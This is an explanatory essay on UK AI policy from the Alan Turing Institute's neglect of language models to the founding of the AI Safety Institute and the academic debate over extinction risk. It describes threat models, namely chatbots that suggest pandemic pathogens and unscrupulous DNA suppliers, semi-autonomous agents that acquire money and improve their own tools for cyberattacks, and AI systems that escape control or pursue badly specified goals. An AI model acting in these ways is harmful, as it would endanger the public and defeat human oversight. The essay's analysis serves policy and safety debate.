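Chalmers answers that senior British computer scientists had built their careers on other approaches. One was symbolic AI, in which programmers give a computer explicit facts and rules to reason with. Another was probabilistic modelling, in which researchers build a statistical model of how their data arose, then use it to draw conclusions and estimate how certain those conclusions are. These models can work well with little data, and researchers can often see why they gave a particular answer. Neural networks need far more data and are much harder to interpret. People trained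 in the older methods, Chalmers says, saw DeepMind's work as a glossier version of 1980s research, and deep learning hardly featured in leading departments' courses between 2018 and 2020.

The AI Council's enthusiasm for small data sets and explainable AI fits this account well. Other evidence suggests that the blind spot was narrower than Chalmers claims. *Turing 2.0* described a research centre on AI for cyber defence that relied entirely on deep reinforcement learning, which is reinforcement learning with neural networks. It also referred admiringly to a system that had beaten the world champions at the video game Dota 2. People at the Institute had little interest in neural networks that learn from enormous quantities of text, but they were not hostile to neural networks in general.

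One reader in alexicon's thread thought that the British doctorate made things worse, because students propose a topic at the start and have about three years to finish, whereas Americans have longer to look around. Another remembered an American student who dropped theorem proving for deep learning in the final year and went on to a job at OpenAI. These are anonymous forum comments, and the doctorate's effect is probably small, but it would slow an already slow system a bit more.

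Lack of computing power is the most plausible-sounding excuse. A third reader reckoned that a university wanting $100 million worth of processors would spend a decade raising the money. Early models cost less than that. The AI Council cited estimates of $5 million to $12 million for training GPT-3, roughly a tenth to a quarter of the Institute's income in the year to March 2020. Those estimates leave out the engineers, the data and the failed attempts. Training such a model would also have taken money from most of the Institute's other research, for a model that OpenAI would soon have surpassed. The government did not commit large sums to computing until the Budget of March 2023, when it promised £900 million.

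This was a good reason not to build a rival to GPT-3, but it did not excuse failing to write about it. Benaich and Hogarth did not need a supercomputer for their report, and the HateCheck team managed with two modest models and ten annotators.

Nobody had asked the Institute to build models, either. In a press report that appears in Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*, Jean Innes, who became chief executive in July 2023, said the Institute had to modernise because the government had founded it for data science. In a later UnHerd article, Chalmers (2025) put more of the blame on the ministers of 2010 to 2015, arguing that they had handed science policy to universities and research councils when they should have invested in critical capabilities.

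One passage in *Turing 2.0* shows how these bodies could have overlooked the subject. The Institute noted that people disagreed about whether it should be advancing the fundamental science of AI. It said it would do such research in support of its grand challenges, and that the research councils were better placed to decide about the rest. The councils were funding a national institute for AI, so each could reasonably have assumed that the other was following the fundamentals.

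The Institute's commercial work drew it further from language models. Chalmers lists projects to forecast demand for British Airways flights, detect telecoms fraud with Accenture and recommend Android games for Samsung. An ex-employee told Chalmers that the Institute would go where the money was. Companies wanted help with their own data, and it is hard to imagine any of them paying in 2019 for a study of where language models were heading.

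Despite these constraints, the Institute could still have given advice, which was inexpensive and clearly within its remit. Academic taste seems a better explanation for its failure to do so than money or mandate, and limited contact with the companies probably made it worse. When Chalmers was writing, one of the 25 people on the Institute's three advisory boards worked for a frontier AI company.

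The Institute's defenders can fairly say that plenty of good research has nothing to do with language models, but they do not claim that all of the Institute's other work was good. *Turing 2.0* had promised impact at scale, but *How to reform a National AI Institute?* (2025), a blog post arguing against the critics, praises the defence and security programme and describes the rest as having "variable mileage".

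### Missing the models and missing the dangers

Missing language models would not prove that the Institute also missed their dangers, and an institute that saw the technology early could still have made the risks worse. For example, if the government had done what Goodson wanted, Britain would have had more people who understood language models, but also more models that anyone could download and modify. Many frontier-AI safety researchers worry about such models because, once people have copies, the developer cannot withdraw them or see how they are used.

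Researchers can also see a danger without foreseeing the technology. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that David Leslie put on the reading list of the Institute's ethics and safety guide, came out in 2016, before the transformer. Leslie's own warning about systems that pursue a badly specified goal did not depend on language models.

*Turing 2.0* contains a clearer case. Among the questions for its cyber defence centre, the Institute asked whether autonomous agents could find vulnerabilities in mainstream software, and whether one could make a credible codebreaker or codebreaker's assistant. These are now standard worries about frontier models. The Institute raised them in March 2023, but it expected the answer to come from deep reinforcement learning, so it was looking for a real danger in a different kind of system. The difference matters in practice because an agent trained to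 attack one simulated network is a tool for specialists, whereas millions of people can ask a chatbot to write malicious code. A test designed for the agent would reveal little about the chatbot.

Still, the critics have a point, and GPT-2 is the best evidence for it. Newspapers covered the model in 2019, the year Leslie's guide came out, because its makers thought it might be too dangerous to release in full. The Institute had a programme called Safe and Ethical AI, so it had good reason to study that danger even if it had no interest in building such models. The feared harm was a flood of convincing fake text, which was close to what its online safety researchers already studied.

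Underrating a system also makes it easy to underrate the harm it could do. Anyone who thinks of a language model as a phone keyboard's autocomplete will see little point in testing whether it could help a novice make a weapon. The Institute's strategy suggests a similar attitude. Under the heading "High-profile misunderstandings", the Institute wrote that public perceptions of AI ranged from "futuristic science-fiction" to real distrust of unfair and opaque algorithms. It offered much in response to the distrust, including codes of practice, regulation and public engagement, but did not address the science fiction again, even to explain why people should not worry.

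The AI Council's briefing of April 2023 allows a rough test of how much the oversight mattered, because the Council had by then caught up with the technology. The briefing listed the harms as bias, false information, misled users, loss of privacy, monopoly, job losses and the marginalisation of vulnerable groups. It called for a better understanding of how AI would affect cyber attack and defence, and briefly referred to malicious uses, but did not mention loss of human control.

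The paper reflected a revised view of what AI could do, but its list of dangers was still mostly the one responsible AI researchers had used for years. This suggests that the omissions came less from overlooking the technology than from a settled view of which harms deserved attention. The paper's proving ground would have divided the work much as AISI and the companies have done since that November, with private firms building the models and a public body testing them, but it would have started with a different idea of what to test for.

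## Parliament, the government and the creation of a separate safety body in 2023

Ministers had already announced their own unit when the AI Council proposed its proving ground in April 2023. They kept the unit inside government instead of giving the work to the Alan Turing Institute, and did not at first intend it to work mainly on safety. By November the unit had become the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and the Council no longer existed.

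A committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, was holding an inquiry into large language models during those months. Its members questioned the heads of the new unit and the Institute, and several of the professors who felt ministers had pushed them aside.

### From building models to testing them

According to the inquiry's final report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the government announced a taskforce on 29 March 2023 to build up British ability in foundation models. On 24 April it promised this Foundation Model Taskforce £100 million. The aims were still largely industrial, since ministers wanted Britain to have "sovereign capabilities", meaning it could build or run such models without depending on foreign suppliers.

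The emphasis changed in the summer. On 7 June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety, and on 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-wrote the *State of AI Report*, as the Taskforce's chair. It announced the end of the AI Council on 7 July. The Lords opened their inquiry the same day, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models* (2023).

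In September ministers renamed the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce, to acknowledge its work on the risks of the newest models. Two days later they disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body concerned with responsible uses of data. The government turned the Taskforce into AISI at the summit, held on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Turing broke codes during the war. The Taskforce's work on national capability and on AI in public services stayed behind in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

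Ministers set up a small unit to catch up on language models and later changed its purpose to safety. By then it had staff, money and the prime minister's attention, so ministers may never have faced a plain choice between the Institute and a new safety laboratory.

AISI also had a bigger budget than the Alan Turing Institute. The government planned to spend about £400 million on AISI by the end of the decade, including £100 million in the first two financial years. AISI's budget for the year to March 2024 was £35.5 million, which left £64.5 million for the following year, when the Turing Institute's entire income was about £49 million.

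### Hogarth, Innes and Lawrence before the Lords

On 12 September 2023 Hogarth, Jean Innes and Neil Lawrence gave evidence together to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, whose *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records what each of them wanted. Hogarth had been in post for 11 weeks, and Innes was about as new to the job. Lawrence spoke for himself rather than for Cambridge. The fourth witness was Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British company that publishes models for others to build on.

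The committee asked what was hype and what was real over the next three years. Hogarth thought people were underrating the technology. Developers had increased the computing power used for a single model 100-million-fold in a decade, and Hogarth said the next decade might bring a further increase of up to a millionfold. The dangers Hogarth put first were criminals using models for cyberattacks and models making biological attacks easier.

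Innes mentioned mass disinformation, sudden effects on jobs, and large, sophisticated cyberattacks, but was most worried about the shortage of time. Parliament passed its law on fertility treatment in 1990, 12 years after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation, and Innes did not think Parliament would have 12 years to deal with AI.

Lawrence would not say which fears were hype, and was more concerned about power. Lawrence compared software engineers to the scribes of the ancient world, who controlled writing when few others could use it, and said a handful of companies might control the models in the same way and persuade governments to write rules that suited them. Lawrence added that social media had done unexpected harm with quite simple algorithms because companies used them on a huge scale to sell advertising.

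None of the witnesses brought up extinction. Hogarth came closest to discussing control when he said that a closed model, which its maker does not publish, leaves a government with something more like an off switch.

These answers differ mainly in the kind of danger they describe. Hogarth's dangers depend on what one model can do, so a team with access to the model can look for them before its release. Lawrence's come from how companies and millions of people use the models, and no laboratory test would find them. Innes listed dangers of both kinds. A testing laboratory would therefore help with Hogarth's worries but do little about Lawrence's.

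They also disagreed about who should assess the risks. Hogarth said that AI companies were marking their own homework. OpenAI had published an account of its safety tests on GPT-4, and DeepMind had examined whether AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, could be misused. Hogarth called these efforts earnest but did not think the arrangement could last. He wanted government researchers who could run and adapt the models themselves.

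Innes preferred the plan in the government's March 2023 White Paper on AI regulation, which left AI to the existing regulators of medicine, finance and other fields, with a central team to track risks and support those regulators. Lawrence also wanted a central observatory and complained that it had dropped out of the discussion. Lawrence asked why the Ministry of Defence was not doing the security work, and thought Britain should work closely with Canada because the United States could ignore either country on its own.

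In the sharpest exchange, Hogarth said the state lacked technical staff. When he arrived at the department, he had found one person with a background in machine learning, who had dropped out of a doctorate to advise the Secretary of State. By then the Taskforce had ten researchers with 50 years' experience of frontier AI between them.

Lawrence, who had worked with government for seven years, was "a little annoyed" by this. The AI Council and UKRI had spent much of that time on groundwork. They had supported two £30 million hubs, one for trustworthy autonomous systems, run mainly from Southampton, and one for responsible AI. The government announced the responsible AI hub at about the same time as a safety summit, and hardly anyone connected the two. Lawrence also thought the Taskforce was getting a lot of attention for its size, given that UKRI spent about £7 billion a year.

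Hogarth and Lawrence both had a point, since Hogarth was describing the staff of a ministry that was short of engineers and Lawrence was describing its outside advisers. But the hubs Lawrence named were for trustworthy and responsible AI, and neither gave the government a team that could find out how a new model would help an attacker.

One peer asked Innes about the growing criticism of the Institute. "I do not accept the criticisms," Innes replied, and mentioned the Institute's partnership with MI5, the domestic security service, and a project with Exeter University on air traffic control. These were respectable answers to a general charge of uselessness, but they had little to do with language models, which were the subject of the inquiry and of the main criticism.

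### The Institute's written evidence

The Alan Turing Institute also sent the committee a long written answer drawing together its researchers' views. The Institute did not number the risks, and listed them in two different orders. The summary began with malicious use, such as fraud, cybercrime, disinformation and help with building weapons. It then listed careless use, such as trusting a model's invented answers, followed by slower harms such as bias, environmental damage and harm to workers. The body of the document began with invented answers, followed by malicious use, copyright and social harms.

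This list was broader than the one the AI Council had drawn up in April, and the Institute treated weapons as a serious risk. It cited an experiment by Emily Soice and colleagues in which chatbots suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic within an hour of questioning. The chatbots also explained how to make the pathogens from synthetic DNA and named suppliers that were unlikely to check orders. The Institute also noted that the White Paper dealt mainly with accidents. Deciding afterwards who was responsible would do little to stop groups that already expected to go to prison.

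The Institute's treatment of extinction was much shorter. It divided risks into those that affect people now and "speculative risks and existential concerns", and complained that media coverage often dwelt on the second group. It wrote that these risks were worth considering but should not distract from bias, misinformation and malicious use.

The Institute gave no reason to think these risks were remote, and another passage in the same document makes that harder to assume. There the Institute explained that many of the past year's new abilities had come from training larger models on more data in the same way. It said that nobody understood why a large model could write a convincing poem when a smaller one could not, and that nobody could predict what still larger models would do. If so, the Institute could call the worst outcomes speculative because nobody had yet seen them, but it could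 not know that they were unlikely.

On loss of control, the Institute suggested that the government draw "red lines" around some uses of language models in decision-making. Its main concern here was autonomous agents, which set themselves one task after another until they reach a goal, because companies and open-source developers were putting more and more resources into them. Agents were a sensible focus, but the Institute did not say where any of the lines should go or who would enforce them.

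Most of its requests were about regulation. It asked ministers to give the White Paper's principles legal force, set out a clear plan for the central team, and consider new funding for regulators. It suggested compulsory audits of models and a rule requiring developers to prove that their systems had certain properties, which an outside expert body would check. It also favoured a register of developers of the most sophisticated models and proposed that the government track large purchases of the processors used to train them.

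The Institute did not ask to do the testing itself. The closest it came was asking for academics to get early access to frontier models and more of the companies' data, arguing that most AI expertise outside industry was in universities, not government. That was true when the Institute wrote it, but three leading companies had promised the government early access in June, and Hogarth was already hiring people to use it.

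### Hall, Calder and who advises ministers

Wendy Hall and Muffy Calder gave evidence together to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 17 October, five weeks after Hogarth's appearance. Calder, a computer scientist at Glasgow, had been chief scientific adviser for Scotland and sat on the prime minister's Council for Science and Technology. The transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), shows that Hall had completely lost touch with policy.

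Hall had co-led the review that shaped the government's approach to AI in 2017, but could not say whether Britain still had a functioning AI strategy. There had been no meetings or briefings since the end of the AI Council. Hall believed the title "national AI skills champion" still applied, but nobody had confirmed it. The department had written to former council members about a pool of experts, like the scientists who advised ministers during the Covid pandemic, but Hall had heard nothing more since the summer.

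Hall complained that ministers had gone down a "tunnel" of safety and security risks and neglected skills, education and the use of AI by industry. Britain had slipped from third to fourth, behind Singapore, in an international ranking of how ready countries were for AI. Hall also complained that when ChatGPT took off, the prime minister and others at that level had looked to OpenAI and other companies for guidance on the threats, and that there had been a good deal of marketing and scaremongering. No independent board was now advising government on AI as a whole.

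Hall thought it would be a mistake to widen the Taskforce's work, and instead proposed a new council, not necessarily with the same people, that would cover the whole strategy and "hold the Government's feet to the fire".

The complaint about advice is the stronger of the two. Hogarth's advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, and senior officials from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the national security staff. At the September session Baroness Harding had pointed out that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth replied that more members were coming and that the board already had a practising doctor, Helen Stokes-Lampard. Hall had a personal reason to object because she had lost an official role, but Harding, who had no such reason, noticed much the same gap.

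Hall was less convincing on extinction. Lord Lipsey compared it to a meteor strike, very unlikely but so terrible that a sensible government would still prepare for it, and asked whether ministers had avoided the question. Hall said AI was not going to kill everyone, certainly not in our lifetimes, and that regulating face recognition mattered more. That did not answer Lipsey, who had already granted that the chance was small and was asking what to do about it.

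Hall also gave the committee a new defence against the charge that academics had missed language models. Hall said that the AI Council had written to the science minister about them and that the Institute had raised the matter too, but that ChatGPT then overtook the discussion. The Council's letter is private, and the earliest Council paper on the subject that the committee cited is the memo of December 2022, so the claim of an earlier warning relies on Hall's testimony.

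Calder was less critical of the government and more critical of the Institute. Calder had seen how the security agencies were approaching AI and was impressed, but said the Institute should have been a resource for government and that it was not clear it had managed to be one. Hall had never seen it that way, and thought it should be a resource for the whole country, coordinating and answering questions while universities did the research. Ministers could hardly be sure what the Institute was for when two such senior academics disagreed about it.

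Florian Ostmann, who led the Institute's work on AI governance, set out its position to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on the next panel that afternoon (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023, second transcript). Ostmann said that existing regulators were often the best people to deal with language models because the risks depend on the use, so a model that writes poetry needs different rules from one that recommends medical treatment. Ostmann also said the Institute used "ethical AI" very broadly, to cover faulty design, malicious use and effects on jobs and democracy.

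Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of AI, pointed out the weakness in this approach. Many risks come from decisions developers make before a model is in use, and very few British regulators had the power to examine those decisions. A health regulator could reject an unreliable medical chatbot, but it could not test whether the underlying general-purpose model could help with cyberattacks, and the White Paper did not clearly give that job to anyone else.

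### What the committee concluded

The committee's conclusions, published in February 2024, were closer to Hall's view than to Hogarth's. The peers thought the government had moved "too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety" and should pay more attention to opportunities and near-term harms. Their specialist adviser was Michael Wooldridge, then still at the Institute. The committee does not say what he advised, and it also heard from many witnesses with no link to the Institute.

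They were more worried about severe risks than this suggests. They used the government's definition of a catastrophe, which is more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or tens of billions of pounds in damage. They judged that language models were unlikely to cause one within three years, but that nobody could rule it out.

The committee described several ways it could happen. A model might help terrorists or a hostile state to make and release a biological or chemical agent, though they would still need some expertise, materials and probably good facilities. A more advanced model might carry out cyberattacks partly on its own, spending money and improving its own tools. A power or water company might come to depend on a model that suddenly failed and that nobody knew how to fix. The committee noted research that found agents capable of the second scenario did not yet exist. Agents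 that act on the internet with little supervision are now common.

The committee was most troubled that nobody would see an AI catastrophe coming. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said the warning signs for a pandemic were well understood, but there were no agreed ones for an AI disaster. The committee called this an intelligence blind spot and asked AISI to publish, as an immediate priority, an account of how a catastrophe might happen and what the warning signs would be. It also wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models, because it thought relying on promises from a few companies would be naive.

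The peers were much more dismissive of the risk of extinction. They thought it almost certain not to happen within three years and highly likely not to happen within ten. In the summary they called wider concerns about it "exaggerated" and said these concerns must not distract policymakers.

The chapter itself is more carefully worded. The committee accepted that the risk was not zero and that experts disagreed. It reported surveys in which some people in the industry put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 10%. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley, told the committee that language models lacked the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, but he could not be sure that researchers would need more than 20 years to develop it. Phil Blunsom, the chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from language models. The committee could reasonably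 treat the danger as distant on that evidence. Calling the concern "exaggerated" is a stronger claim, and it depends on how much concern one thinks is warranted.

### Why ministers did not use the Institute

The government's reasons for creating a separate body have to be pieced together, mainly from the answers of Hogarth and Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI. The best-supported reason is speed. Sunak had asked Hogarth to assemble a research team rapidly, and Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the Secretary of State. By September, seven weeks before the summit, Hogarth had ten researchers and an advisory board. The Institute would have struggled to move as fast, because it had a new chief executive, an outside review under way and a board on which every trustee had a veto.

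Camrose gave a similar reason for closing the AI Council and the data ethics board. He said the government wanted to be more agile, and that it had not lost interest in responsible innovation or found their advice inadequate.

Lawrence's objection to the Taskforce drew on experience of introducing machine learning at Amazon. An organisation can put new experts in one central group, which absorbs difficult technology quickly but has trouble spreading it. Or it can place them in the teams that have the problems, which is slower but more likely to produce something people use. Lawrence was not against the Taskforce and said that a small unit with backing from the top could prompt an organisation to act, but feared that it would remain isolated. This concern applies more to the Taskforce's original purpose of improving public services than to testing models, which a small central team can do.

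Pay is a weaker reason for creating a separate body than it seems. Hogarth said the people the Taskforce wanted could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector, and Innes agreed that no public body could carry on as before when companies had such large budgets for staff and processors. This shows that hiring was hard, but a ministry cannot match Silicon Valley salaries any more than the Turing can. The Taskforce's recruits presumably came for the work and the influence.

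Salaries were also a small part of the cost. About 87% of AISI's first-year budget was capital spending, and the remainder, which typically covers pay and administration, came to less than £5 million. The Alan Turing Institute could have found that sort of money, but not the £31 million in capital.

Access to the companies mattered more. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised the British government early access to their models, and they had an obvious reason to cooperate with a body that answered to the prime minister. Some of the testing also required secret information. To judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen or a cyberattack is dangerous, testers need people who know about real attacks, and Hogarth wanted to bring AI researchers together with the state's experts on such threats.

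The promise led to AISI and its American counterpart testing a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They published their joint evaluation in November 2024. Anthropic would probably not have given the same access to 13 universities.

The argument from secrecy is less decisive, because the Institute already worked with the security services. Lawrence told the Lords that it had been very active in bringing machine-learning researchers together on security problems. Ministers could have built a security-cleared team around that programme, but they would have had to keep it apart from the rest of the Institute, which would have made it a separate body in most important respects.

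A government unit that is close to AI companies may come to see things as they do. Hogarth had invested in AI companies and had to sell holdings to take the unpaid job. The committee found no suggestion of a link between those investments and the change of policy, and praised Hogarth's public spirit. But it wanted the government to publish more about how it managed such conflicts, and to confirm within six months of an appointment that this work was complete. The committee also saw a real and growing risk that companies would capture the people meant to oversee them, so it recommended that the department bring in outsiders to challenge its thinking.

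Of the possible reasons for creating a separate body, doubt about academic advice is the hardest to prove. Ministers closed two expert boards in ten weeks, and Hogarth told the Lords that many of the best academics had left for companies because only companies could pay for the computing. Calder's remark about the Institute suggests that some within the academic establishment shared these doubts. However, Camrose denied that poor advice was the reason, and Hogarth was recruiting from universities. Ministers probably still saw a use for academics but thought that a committee of them could not replace a team able to test a model.

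### The part left to the Institute and the universities

University researchers contributed to the new body, but mostly as individuals. Yarin Gal, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, became the Taskforce's research director, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped to plan its research before the summit. In 2024 Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, joined AISI as a research director. The Taskforce recruited people from universities, as Hogarth had said it would, rather than commissioning their departments to do the work.

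At the department's request, Lawrence took the smaller role of chairing a group that suggested projects to the Taskforce. Its members wanted researchers to work alongside public servants, for example in call centres, to understand the problems there. The group made no suggestions on defence because people in that field are hard to reach. Its proposals suited the Taskforce as it was in April better than as it was by September.

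The Institute was one of the government's official partners for events before the Bletchley Park summit, along with the Royal Society, the British Academy and the trade body techUK, and was invited to the summit itself. Its written evidence had welcomed the summit as a chance for countries to agree on shared risks. The Institute's role was consultative, and the government kept the testing and the negotiations for itself.

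The Institute had more influence on Parliament. The Lords used its definitions and cited its evidence on malicious use, cyberattacks and disinformation. Some of that material came from its policy research centre on security, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). In 2023 CETaS published a guide for policymakers on resilience to AI risk with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks. Such formal ties are hard to find in the Institute's earlier records, and this one came through its security side, not through Safe and Ethical AI.

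There are few signs that the Alan Turing Institute and AISI cooperated up to the end of 2024. The Lords' chronology of the Taskforce and AISI does not mention the Institute, and the outside panel that reviewed the Institute in 2023 thought the relationship between the two was unsettled. The committee proposed bringing AISI closer to academics in general, through secondments from universities and civil society and through advisers who know about ethics and social science as well as security. The government replied on 2 May 2024. According to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), the Lords did not debate the report in their chamber until 21 November, after Sunak had lost an election and a year after AISI was set up.

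## How senior academics argued about extinction risk

British academics had already been arguing in public about extinction risk from AI for nine months when a Lords committee called concern about it "exaggerated" in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety, a charity in San Francisco, started the argument in May 2023 by publishing a one-sentence statement that asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures signed it, including the heads of the top American laboratories, according to AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026).

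Signatories with posts at British universities included David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, and David Silver, who worked for both University College London and Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton, the British-born pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, also signed. The statement gave no probability of extinction, no account of how it might happen and no remedy, so people could sign it for different reasons.

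Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, wrote that AI posed many dangers but that "there is no existential threat or any evidence for one". The comment appears in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, a collection of responses for journalists. Sharkey blamed most of the risk on people's "stupidity" in believing the hype, and cited inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing, the courts, job interviews and airports.

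Sharkey was making several complaints at once. Sceptics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, and that present systems have nothing like the abilities people warn about. They also say that the warnings serve the companies that issue them, and that nobody has evidence for the probabilities people quote. These complaints need separate answers, because any of them could be true while the others are false. For example, a company might exaggerate a real danger for gain.

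### Present harms and future ones

People at the Institute tended to criticise talk of extinction as a distraction. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow there, wrote in *New Scientist* in June 2023 that claims about superintelligent AI were frightening mainly because they drew attention away from today's problems. The Institute was milder in its evidence to the Lords that year, accepting that extinction was worth considering. Michael Wooldridge had sorted the dangers in a similar way before ChatGPT. His book *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020) covers machine takeover in a chapter on how people imagine AI going wrong, and unemployment, bias, fake news and autonomous weapons in a chapter on how it might actually go wrong.

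Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor who had told the Lords that he worried about the power of a few companies, argued in a BBC interview in October 2025 that big technology companies' stories about artificial general intelligence distract people from AI's benefits as well as its harms. He thought it extraordinary that ordinary people could now tell a machine what they wanted and perhaps have it done, and said the stories were keeping everyone from working out how to use this to make life better.

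The complaint is partly a factual claim that attention moved and partly a judgement that it moved to something less deserving. The best British evidence for the shift is that ministers disbanded the data ethics board just as the Taskforce turned to safety. There is no sign, however, that the Taskforce's money came out of research on bias.

Whether extinction risk is a distraction depends on how likely extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million can fairly call the subject a distraction, but someone who puts it at one in ten will think most other subjects are distractions. Sceptics who use the word therefore need a separate argument that the risk is small.

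Two Cambridge researchers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that it was a mistake to split the debate into near-term and long-term camps, because the two sets of problems are connected. They were partly right. A regulator with the power to demand a company's test results could check them for prejudice against patients or for signs that a system would help someone make weapons. But specialists' time is harder to share, because someone who spends a year finding out what a chatbot knows about pathogens cannot spend that year checking airport cameras.

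### What machines can do

If current systems are feeble and likely to stay so, there is good reason to think the danger is small. Wooldridge's comparison of language models with a phone's autocomplete supports this view. Lawrence has a broader objection, that general intelligence is not a coherent goal. He told the BBC that an "artificial general intelligence" made no more sense than an "artificial general vehicle". He had flown to Kenya in an airliner, gone to the university by car and walked to the cafeteria, and no single vehicle could make all three journeys.

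The analogy is a good argument against treating intelligence as a single quantity, like height, but a weaker reason for reassurance. Wings get in the way in a cafeteria, but learning chemistry does not make a model worse at writing code, and the same models now do both. A machine also would not have to be best at everything to be dangerous.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who taught at Bath before moving to Berlin, has argued for years that superintelligence already exists. In Bryson's account, human societies have been raising their own intelligence with tools since the invention of writing and have used it to crowd out other species, and AI speeds this up. Bryson therefore argues that the people who own the machines are the ones to control, and that treating a machine as an agent in its own right helps its owners escape blame.

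Krueger starts from almost the same observation but reaches the opposite conclusion. He says in ITPro's *Why risk analysts think AI now poses a serious threat* that humans drove many species extinct by reshaping the environment, and that if AI comes to reshape the world more than people do, people may find it very hard or impossible to live in. Bryson and Krueger disagree about whether AI's owners will stay in control. Bryson's point about blame doesn't settle that, because owners can be responsible for a system they no longer control.

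Researchers' early expectations about AI help explain why so many dismissed the question. Krueger (2023) wrote in *Facing ai extinction*, published in *New Scientist*, that before deep learning took off in 2012 he did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime. Most senior professors had formed their expectations well before then, which fits Alex Chalmers's account of British computer science, and little in their own work gave them reason to change their minds.

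On 16 September 2026, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, about their "extreme concern" at the pace of AI and what it meant for humanity and civilisation. Almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). The signatories cited evidence from their own field, mathematics, where they said the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic had gone in three months from the level of a strong student to solving several open questions at the forefront of research.

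This greatly weakens the argument that AI is too feeble to be dangerous. Models dismissed as autocomplete were expected to fall well short of original mathematics, but they produced it. However, a mathematician can prove theorems without money, allies or access to anyone else's computer, and a machine trying to harm people would need some of those. The signatories were experts on how fast the models were improving, and much less so on whether a very capable machine would turn on people.

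### Gowers changes his mind, slowly

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, set out his thinking on 16 October in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026). He does not claim to be original or try to persuade readers of a particular estimate of the risk. The piece is valuable because Gowers had been a sceptic and explains the reasoning behind his scepticism.

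The post begins with Gowers's decision to join the scientific panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman, another mathematician, set up in September. Tsimerman had announced on receiving a Fields Medal that summer that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers accepted his invitation, though he was no expert and was less worried than Tsimerman, because he did not know how worried he ought to be and, with stakes this high, wanted as many people as possible to be thinking about it.

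Tsimerman admits that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more than better theory from mathematicians. But if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million, since the world has a little over eight billion people.

The multiplication is correct if the 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, for example a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If it means a thousandth of the existing risk, then at a risk of 10% the saving drops to about 800,000 lives, which is still a great many. But the 0.1% is a supposition, and nobody has shown that mathematicians can achieve it or that their efforts could not backfire. Because the calculation multiplies by eight billion lives, almost any activity looks worthwhile if it is assumed to reduce extinction risk slightly. Gowers could defend a few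 people's time this way, but a government could not use the same sum to decide how to spend a research budget.

Gowers admits that he had actively resisted thinking about the subject because he feared what he might have to do if he became convinced. He says that a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years is not an extreme estimate in some circles. If he came to believe it, he asks, could he look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk? He compares this avoidance to not reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after someone told him that nobody could read it and stay a meat-eater.

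Critics of the Institute attribute academic scepticism about extinction risk to intellectual fashion or the universities' interest in grants. Most accounts leave out another possible motive, which is that even a disinterested professor might avoid a belief that would greatly disrupt his life. This motive cannot explain every sceptic, and people who have reorganised their careers around the danger also have reasons not to drop the belief.

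Gowers then describes the debate as a stack of layers. The bottom layer holds the arguments that occur to people when they first think about the subject. Above it are the common rejoinders, then the answers to those, and so on. Gowers finds it disheartening when climate sceptics repeat a bottom-layer argument whose answer anyone could look up in seconds, and he realised he had been doing the same about AI. In January 2025 he had recorded a three-hour conversation, never released, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer best known for predicting that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Gowers suspects it wasn't released mainly because his arguments were too basic to interest Yudkowsky.

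Gowers's main argument in that conversation was that an AI would need to have wants in order to want to kill everyone, and it was not clear to him that it had any. The usual reply, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does not depend on the machine's inner life. A chess program does not want to win in the way a thirsty person wants water, but it still defends its queen and punishes mistakes, and an opponent does best to treat it as if it wanted to win. Likewise, a system could maximise a badly chosen score, the danger David Leslie described in the Institute's 2019 guide, without having any feelings.

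Someone who accepts this can still reply that a chess program pursues its goal only on a chessboard. A language model may write fluently about plans without having any that last beyond the conversation. The argument has now moved past the bottom layer, and the way to take it further is to look at what AI systems do when people leave them to work on their own.

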